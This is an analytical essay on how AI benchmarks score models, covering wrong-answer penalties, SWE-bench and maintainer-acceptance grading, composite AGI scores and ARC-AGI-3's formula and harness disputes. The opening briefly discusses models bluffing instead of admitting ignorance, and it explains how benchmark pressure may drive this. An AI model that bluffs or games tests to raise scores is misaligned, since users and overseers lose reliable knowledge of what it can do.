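The differences between models also show that pressure from benchmarks, which Kalai and colleagues use to explain bluffing, can't be the whole explanation. Google and Anthropic compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in Artificial Analysis' tests. Developers evidently have a good deal of freedom to train models that admit ignorance.

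### All-or-nothing marking

Benchmark builders also have to decide how to score partly correct answers. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark about professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion experts wrote for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% in September 2026. A model that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would score 0%, while one that met all of them on a third of the tasks and none on the rest would score 33%. An accountant who checks everything anyway might well prefer the first model.

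Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark for legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even when the document meets every criterion.

### Two meanings of correct code

Benchmark builders disagree about what makes an answer to a coding problem correct. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the project's code, and the change counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these problems that people had checked.

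Automatic tests take little effort to run and normally produce the same result every time, but they can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose a shop's software crashes when a customer orders zero items. If a programmer makes it display "Please choose a quantity" but the test checks for "Invalid quantity", a good repair fails. A programmer could also make the software ignore all errors, which would pass the test but hide the next fault.

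In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified as a measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Neither objection depends on a view about which software is worth writing. A test that rejects correct solutions is flawed even for someone who cares only about whether code works.

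The coding company Cognition uses another standard in FrontierCode 2.0, which it launched in October 2026. The benchmark has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether a maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project). Maintainers look after a project's code, often for years, so they also care whether a change is easy to read and fits with the rest of the code. The best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%, for Fable 5.2.

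Scoring code by whether it passes tests can rank systems differently from scoring it by whether maintainers would accept it. Suppose systems P and Q each write 100 code changes. Of P's changes, 80 pass the tests and maintainers would accept 40. Of Q's, 70 pass and maintainers would accept 55. A student who needs a program for one afternoon would sensibly choose P, while a bank that will run the code for 20 years would be better off with Q.

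Scoring code only by tests involves a value judgment, as does scoring it by whether a maintainer accepts it. The judgment is more obvious with acceptance, because the maintainer's verdict is openly an evaluation, but a score based only on tests gives no credit for readable code and so treats readability as worthless. A weakness of acceptance is that one maintainer may reject a change that another would welcome, so the score depends partly on whose taste the benchmark's builder relied on.

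### The score as a plain fact

A defender of neutral measurement can accept all this and still argue that once someone has fixed the tasks and the scoring rule, the score is a fact. With a penalty of one point, A scores 20 and B scores 40, whatever anyone thinks of guessing. Even a maintainer's verdict is a fact about what she would accept.

This is correct, so a benchmark built on value judgments can still give objective results. It also suggests that testers can handle disputes about penalties by publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can calculate the score for any penalty they like, as with the driving test's error counts. Artificial Analysis nearly does this. It reports accuracy and the hallucination rate as well as the net score, so readers can work out the penalty at which the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Carbon reverses.

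Publishing more numbers helps less with the choice of tasks, because nobody can recalculate results for questions that were never asked. A fixed rule also can't determine what to call the score. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of these questions correctly, but the claim that it knows more than Carbon needs further evidence, including evidence that Carbon declined questions because it didn't know the answers rather than because its developers had made it cautious.

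Developers also respond to scoring rules once they are public. If a popular benchmark had a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, developers would have a reason to build models that answer only when they are at least 90% sure. A pharmacist might welcome this, but someone with a rare disease and no specialist nearby might prefer a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

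## Combining many results into one score

Separate results for each task let readers apply their own priorities, but people often want to know how close AI has come to human ability overall. Anyone who combines the results into one score has to decide how much each result counts and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines results from ten domains into one score for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop CHC theory, the hierarchy of human mental abilities with g at the top. The standard for AGI is the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". The paper adapts the domains from CHC theory and gives each one 10% of the total. It lists tasks for each domain, many of them similar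 to tests that psychologists give to people. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100% and counts as AGI.

The table shows what percentage of the points in each domain two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
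| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Working memory holds information while a system uses it. Storage means learning something new and remembering it later, such as the plot of a film watched last weekend. Neither model earned any points for storage. Retrieval includes coming up with ideas and words quickly, which both models did fairly well, and recalling facts without inventing any, for which neither earned points.

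Much stronger models have appeared since, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model against the list of tasks, though two graders could disagree. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's profile in September to represent leading models. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to where AI stands now, but it shows how much a total depends on how it is calculated.

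### Which abilities are on the list

Some of the tasks favour people from particular places. The history examples include the goals of the American civil rights movement in the 1950s, and one current affairs task is to name the president of the United States. A historian in Jakarta might struggle with these and do very well on Indonesian questions that the list doesn't contain. The effect on the total is small, because history counts for only 2 points out of 100 and correct English usage for another 3. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. GPT-5 got full marks for history and English usage, so the choice of tasks would matter more for a model trained mostly on Indonesian text.

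Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. This seems reasonable, since a pianist who breaks a wrist doesn't become less intelligent. But vision and hearing make up a fifth of the total, and other domains also require them. GPT-4 could not process sound, so it lost ten points for hearing and two more for working memory. Hearing therefore counts for at least 12% of the total.

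A deaf historian would lose many of the same points and score below 100%, although she clearly has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are describing a machine that matches a typical educated adult, not testing people. That would justify including hearing, but not giving it as much weight as reasoning.

### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to prioritise breadth and cover the major areas of cognition, though they grant that other weights could be reasonable. Breadth follows from their definition, because an AI that is brilliant at mathematics and useless at everything else isn't versatile. But the definition doesn't determine the number of domains, and with equal weights an ability counts for more if someone divides it into more domains.

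Three of the ten domains concern memory. If they were a single domain, GPT-5's score in it would be the average of 40, 0 and 40, or about 27. The average of the resulting eight domains is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 27 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 8 ≈ 65.

There is a case for at least part of this merger. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that CHC theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Merging only those two gives GPT-5 a score of 61%.

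The weights are also unequal within some domains. Speech recognition is worth four of the ten points for hearing, while rhythm and musical judgment are worth one each. GPT-5 scored zero on three of the five hearing skills but still got 60% for hearing, because it recognised speech well and had a fairly good voice. Weighting skills equally within every domain would lower its hearing score to 33% and its total to 53%.

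Jolakoski and colleagues needed a single number for a mathematical model of how AI affects human thinking. They left out vision and hearing and sorted the other eight domains into a reasoning group and a knowledge group. Using a formula for composite scores, they put GPT-5 at about 54% of a human reference value. They describe this figure as a calibration rather than a validated comparison with people.

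Reynolds objects that equal weights are not neutral, because they amount to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. They penalise a slow system as much as one that retains nothing, even though the slow system can still learn and reason over time and the other cannot build on its experience. Reynolds would base the weights mainly on how closely each ability correlates with g in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. An illustrative set includes 14% for reasoning, 13% each for mathematics and general knowledge, and 6% for speed.

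But this set gives memory storage only 7%, so GPT-5's total rises to about 64%, even though its missing memory was one of the main reasons for the objection. Reynolds would also test memory separately, by teaching a system something and checking whether it still knows it in later sessions. Correlations between human abilities are a doubtful basis for these weights, because hardly any human combines perfect mathematics with no lasting memory, as GPT-5 does.

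Aguilera Briones concludes that the list of domains has an external basis in CHC theory, but that the weights and the method of combining domain scores remain discretionary. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under all the weights above, and no set of weights could put GPT-4 first because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

In an ordinary average, ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. Compensability is the degree to which a combined score lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. The British driving test allows very little of this, since perfect parking cannot make up for a serious fault at a junction.

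Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

The case of Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, supports both sides. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

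AI developers can partly make up for missing memory by giving a model a long record of earlier work to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. How much the missing memory matters depends on the job. Someone who wants letters translated loses little if the system forgets each one, but a teacher would want it to remember which mistakes a pupil made last month.

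Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

M<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n]<sup>1/p</sup>,

where s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the domain scores and p determines how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores have more influence. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all n scores multiplied together, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, whereas two scores of 50 give 50 every time.

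Fourati's final measure is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (The calculation starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, the figure in another version of Hendrycks and colleagues' abstract, instead of 57%.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million, but the result depends heavily on the floor chosen. Written as fractions, GPT-5's other nine scores multiply to about 0.0073. Multiplying this by one in a million and taking the tenth root gives 15%, while a floor of 1% gives 39%. Fourati's final measure depends less on the floor, but for the 57% profile the same change still raises it from about 23% to about 36%.

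Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect. Ordinary tests cannot detect a success rate close to one in a million. If a model failed all 100 memory tasks, its long-run success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. A floor of 1% would therefore be at least as easy to defend, although it more than doubles the geometric mean.

In support of the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, and easier puzzles might have produced a result close to 58%.

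A measure like Fourati's is still useful to anyone who needs a system that learns on the job. It would give Hendrycks and colleagues' imaginary system, with 90% overall and no memory storage, only about 38%, which is a much clearer warning than 90%. The 90% figure is more useful to the person with letters to translate.

The next table applies these methods to the published profiles. The last row gives Fourati's own results.

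| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27 | 57 |
| Equal weights within each domain as well | 26 | 53 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 28 | 61 |
| All three memory domains merged | 29 | 65 |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30 | 64 |
| Geometric mean with a floor of 1% | 9 | 39 |
| Geometric mean with a floor of one in a million | 0.2 | 15 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

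### When weights hardly matter

It is easy to exaggerate how much weights matter for a ranking. In 1938 the American statistician Samuel Wilks showed that if tests correlate positively, different weighted totals of the same tests agree more and more closely as the number of tests grows. Suppose ten tests with equally spread scores all have a correlation of r with one another. One person takes the plain average, and another counts five of the tests three times as much as the other five. The correlation between their totals is

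√[(r + (1 − r)/10) / (r + (1 − r)/8)].

If the tests are unrelated, this is 0.89. It rises to 0.98 when r is 0.3, and to 0.997 when r is 0.8.

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights usually predicted outcomes better than experts did, and nearly as well as carefully calculated weights. In one example, subtracting how often couples argued from how often they made love gave a good prediction of how happy they said they were. Dawes thought choosing the right facts mattered much more than weighting them precisely.

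If AI models' results on different benchmarks correlate strongly, a programmer and a teacher with quite different priorities should still rank the models in nearly the same order. This is probably the best argument that value judgments about how to weight the results do little harm.

Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on each of five major benchmarks, a single weighted total accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with roughly half of the variation in people's test scores.

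Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one general factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who put the figure at about 66%.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing very different models. Among children aged 3 to 12, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but among eight-year-olds the correlation is much weaker. Likewise, newer language models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Kearns found that the dominant factor in one large set of results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Wilks's result holds whatever causes the correlations, so rankings can be stable even if the general factor isn't a real ability. But rankings of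 models of similar size and age may be less stable, because their results may correlate less.

Krakauer's data are tentative evidence of this. On four benchmarks, a single total accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure fell to 80% for the next six months and to 64% after that, when companies began releasing models specialised in reasoning. The last group contained only four models, too few to confirm the trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Correlations can also fall simply because most models score close to full marks.

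The research group Epoch AI relies on the general pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 to set the scale. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scores 161.7. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so either could be the better model, but both are clearly ahead of GPT-5.

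### Close races, levels and thresholds

Two weightings can produce extremely highly correlated scores and still rank the leading models differently. If models' combined scores have a standard deviation of ten points, switching between two totals that correlate at 0.997 typically moves a model by about 0.8 points relative to the others. A shift of that size hardly affects a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it could easily change which model comes first in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averages four equally weighted categories of tests. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the three leading models in version 4.0 scored 50, 49 and 48 points.

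A high correlation also leaves room for exceptions. Suppose system C scores 60 in all ten domains, while system D scores 100 in six of them and 0 in the other four. Both have an ordinary average of 60, though such a contrast may be rare among actual models. Anyone choosing between C and D needs to know which domains the work requires, and can't learn this from strong correlations among hundreds of other models.

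Correlations can't show whether the level of a score is meaningful, because subtracting 20 points from every model's score leaves them unchanged. According to The Decoder, the top score on the same index fell from 73 to 50 between versions because the new version had harder tests. By October 2026 the tests had changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed several once-popular ones, such as MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, under "legacy evaluations". The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this confusion by adjusting for difficulty, but its units are arbitrary. A score of 162 doesn't mean 8% more capability than 150, just as 16.2 °C isn't 8% hotter than 15 °C. The score also doesn't show how far a model is from a well-educated adult.

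A correlation analysis can miss an ability completely. If every model scores zero for memory storage, that domain cannot correlate with anything, so it has no effect on the general factor, even though it lowers every model's AGI score by as much as ten points.

A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain, so the same systems qualify under any weighting that includes every domain and under any of Fourati's averages. This is an advantage of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because their choice of 10% per domain cannot change which systems count as AGI. The weights and the type of average matter for any lower threshold. If a law applied to systems above 50%, it would cover GPT-5 under the ordinary average but not under Fourati's measure.

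Estimates of when models will reach 100% are just as sensitive to the choice of average. The ordinary average rose from 27% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 57% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029. Fourati's measure rose from 7% to 24% and would reach 100% in about 2036. Two models are too few for a reliable forecast, but people who use different averages could disagree by seven years about the same two profiles. The same method would predict that memory storage, where both models scored zero, will never improve.

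## Test conditions and the comparison with people

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage applies to the model alone, but the software around a model (the harness) can let it save notes or earlier reasoning and reread them. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games, changing the harness raised one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, stepping on a switch changes a symbol on the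 far side of the screen, and the player has to notice the change and work out why it matters.

### The scoring formula

If the benchmark counted only finished games, a program could get full marks by trying every key until something worked. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level, a, with a human baseline, h. The level's score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)<sup>2</sup>).

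An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25%, not 50%, and one that needs 40 earns about 6%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline, and a level it hasn't finished scores zero. (Read literally, the formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. The weights rise from 1 for the first level to 2 for the second, and so on, because the early levels are tutorials that a player can sometimes pass by luck. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. The final result is the unweighted average of the game scores.

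Squaring never changes which of two AIs does better on a single level, but it can reverse their order in an average across levels. Suppose a game has five levels. System A finishes all of them, taking 14 actions for every 10 in the baseline. System B matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth.

| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels finished, equal weights | 100 | 80 |
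| Levels finished, later levels count more | 100 | 67 |
| Efficiency without squaring, later levels count more | 71 | 67 |
| Efficiency squared, later levels count more (ARC-AGI-3) | 51 | 67 |

The paper defends squaring by arguing that if taking twice as many actions earned half marks, it would be hard to tell a nearly human performance from a clearly worse one. That aim is reasonable, but the rule also ranks B above A, although only A can win the game.

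The cap of 115% lets an AI score 100% despite doing worse than the baseline on one level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from April, however, explains a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level. An AI that takes 7% fewer actions than the baseline on four of the five levels can take twice as many as the baseline on the second level and still score 100%, because (13 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.25) / 15 is more than 1. ARC Prize had raised the cap from 100% so that one weak level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game.

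The formula also leaves out everything that happens between actions. A model can reason for an hour or run a program before it presses a key, with no effect on its score. The paper lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system might save, and calls replacing all of them with a count of actions an "opinionated decision". It gives two good reasons for doing so. Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, and people and machines both take actions, whereas nobody knows how to compare a minute of human thought with a minute of computation.

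Counting a different resource can reverse the result. In one test in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. At list prices, the run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of human testers at about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for finishing. If testers finish about 42% of the games they try, as they did in the public set, they cost roughly $35 per finished game. Astra therefore cost about nine times as much as the human testers, although it used about half as many actions as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost next to the score, so readers can take it into account.

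### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session. They had one attempt at each game, without instructions, and most games had about ten testers. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, which is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games.

The claim is true of people collectively, in the way that people can speak every living language. No tester tried more than a small part of the collection, since a session covered about nine games. The rule also lets through some games that most people can't finish. If each of ten testers has a 20% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two of them do is

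1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>9</sup> ≈ 62%.

In the public set, all ten testers of the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts. OpenAI used the logs of these games to estimate that the average tester would score 48% under the official formula. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its own models were doing badly, but the estimate is quite plausible, since testers finished fewer than half of their games.

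The average tester scores well below 100% because the baseline leaves out those who fail. Suppose five of ten testers finish a level, in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40, the median of the five, so the person who sets it came third out of ten. In the game that 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from the slower of the two. An AI that matches it has done as well as the second-best of 14 people, whereas one that matches the baseline in the easiest game has done only about as well as a typical tester. A forum commenter, momom2, makes the related objection that the baseline may be close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others.

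ARC Prize has also described the baseline in different ways. It originally used the second-best player on each level. In April it switched to the median player, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best possible result out of reach. The paper, dated six days later, uses the "upper-median best" human. Its example shows that this means the slower of the two middle players when the number of finishers is even. The September post describes the baseline only as the median among players who finished the level. If four people finish in 20, 30, 50 and 60 actions, the paper's rule gives a baseline of 50 and an ordinary median gives 40. An AI that takes 50 actions would then score 100% under the paper's rule and 64% under the ordinary median.

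The change from second-best to median matters more. In the example with five finishers, it moves the baseline from 30 actions to 40, which raises the score of an AI that takes 40 actions from 56% to 100%. ARC Prize reported that the new rules raised scores by only half a percentage point, but models were scoring below 1% when it announced them, so the rules could add little.

The baseline is still useful because it is a standard that people met on their first attempt, and few benchmarks have one as good. But "human level" here means the level of people who succeeded, so an AI can fall well short of it and still do better than the average person tested.

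### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize tested models on 55 semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the AI companies' servers during a test. Every model got the same five short sentences of instructions and no tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%.

ARC Prize kept the set-up this bare because it had concluded that a harness built with particular games in view mostly measures the intelligence of the people who designed it. It had hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in view, and then tried these harnesses on the other public games. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run code on its record of past moves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released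 a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them proves.

Other teams built harnesses anyway. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The team did not change the models themselves. Part of the 99% came from using a stronger model to rerun any game with a score below 80 and keeping the better result.

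OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record on the semi-private games that month with 7.8%, until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed the lead to better reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another explanation for Sol's low score. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the earlier thinking, and compaction, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,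 and the model wrote only about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize answered that it tests all models the same way, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder noted a remaining disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, the test conditions were less equal than they appeared.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, adds retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI lets users set the model's reasoning effort, and ARC Prize tried six settings.

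| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's results much more than the effort setting did. Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at the highest. The 99.9% figure is the best of six results, each from a single run, so "about 98%" would be a fairer summary of the column.

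Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had done so too, and notes that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The same article says that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but Nvidia's result appears to be self-reported and from the public games, while the 30.2% comes from the semi-private ones.

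ARC Prize now publishes and labels results from both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores from its December announcement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for the same models, evidently from the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

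Anthropic's model leads by 11 points in one column, and OpenAI's leads by two in the other. Fable and Argon are nearly tied with the adapter and 31 points apart without it.

Small models can gain even more from a good set-up. ARC Prize also runs a competition in which the software has nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules in files. Another entrant scored 16.53 with the same base model. (Frieder also gave some versions of the model extra training, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.)

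### Equal conditions or normal use

ARC Prize wants to compare models when they all get the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with that interface and decide for itself what to write down. The standard harness has a practical advantage too, because it still distinguishes between the leading models and the adapter no longer does.

OpenAI wants the test to match the way people use its models. It trains them to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures the models under conditions that ChatGPT users don't face. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection seems weak because, as TNW says, the system's adapter relies on documented features that any developer can turn on.

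"Equal conditions" is an ambiguous term, because identical conditions can favor some test-takers over others. Giving every runner size 42 shoes treats them all alike but favors those whose feet fit. Similarly, a model trained to write full notes will lose less performance under the standard harness than one trained to rely on private reasoning. Whether that is unfair depends on whether good note-taking is part of the ability the test is meant to measure.

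OpenAI's side has the better argument about the comparison with people. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. The human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next, and retained reasoning gives a model roughly the same ability. The same argument counts against more elaborate harnesses, since the human testers didn't even have a notepad. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write code, and for a maze game with guards, Astra built its own maze solver, combat solver and patrol solver.

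Some of the dispute is factual. ARC Prize originally worried that harnesses encode knowledge of particular games, and one can check this by trying them on games their designers haven't seen. The Duke harness failed on one such game. The adapter passed easily, since it contains no advice about games and raised Astra's score on the semi-private set. The website Noqta reports that Chollet makes a similar distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that are open to every user.

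Both sides accept that Astra scores 62.7% under one set of conditions and about 98% under the other. The remaining question, which of these is its real score, doesn't seem to have a factual answer. It is a bit like asking whether a learner who can drive an automatic but not a manual can really drive. A British driving licence states which kind of car the holder may drive. ARC Prize takes a similar approach, and writes in its testing policy that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

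Someone who has to act on the results still needs to decide which question they should answer. The standard column is more relevant to a company that will run several providers' models in its own simple software, while the adapter is the better guide for a person who uses ChatGPT. Anyone worried about how a model could be misused should want the strongest harness available, because a low score from a weak harness would be falsely reassuring. No further experiment on Astra could show that one of these people has picked the wrong column, because they want different things from a test.

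It is also risky to say that Astra beats the average person even with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, while OpenAI's estimate of 48% for human testers is for the public ones. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its testing policy. Sol did better on the public games, which supports the paper's description, but a result from one weak model is thin evidence.

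### What the games measure

Even under agreed conditions, a low score doesn't show which ability is missing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games isolate abstract reasoning. But a person sees coloured shapes, while the official test sends the model each frame as text, in effect a table of 4,096 numbers. Both formats contain the same information, but the shapes are much easier to read.

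Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that how well models do depends on perception rather than planning. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of a public game from four kinds of input.

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Table of numbers | 200–300, level not finished |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture with a description of its parts | 12 |
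| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline for this level is about 10. Under the official formula, the same model would go from zero to full marks without reasoning any better. Banwait tried each version only once, on a single easy level, so the exact numbers mean little, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop from hundreds of actions to a couple of dozen.

The ARC Prize paper had already denied that perception holds models back. Its evidence was that Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly with the Duke harness, although the frame format was unchanged. This evidence is inconclusive because the harness let the model process its record of the game with code, which may have helped it read the grid as well as plan.

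Banwait's conclusion goes too far in the other direction. In a second experiment, the model ran out of actions on a harder level when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when it also had a briefing. The briefing explained what each object does and how the parts of the level depend on one another. Discovering this is most of the game, so the experiment shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not that it had failed to see anything in the screenshots.

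Part of the trouble is that the word "perception" is ambiguous. For one long run of a different model, Banwait attributes 72% of the points lost on stalled games to wrong beliefs about what an object is or does. Mistaking a wall for open floor is a failure of perception in the ordinary sense. Failing to guess that a cross is a switch is closer to a failure of reasoning, and ARC Prize deliberately tests for it under the name "modeling", which means turning raw observations into a picture of how the game works. So two researchers could agree about every mistake a model made and still disagree about whether the test had measured its reasoning.

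Perception also can't be the main obstacle for the strongest models. Astra finished practically everything with the adapter, which changes its memory but not its perception of the frames. It is much less clear how far the models that scored below 1% in March lacked reasoning, memory or a good view of the board. Testing the same models with pictures and with numbers, on many games and several times each, would help to separate these causes. It would also be worth giving the numbers to a few human testers, who would probably use many actions too.

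## Rival definitions of artificial general intelligence

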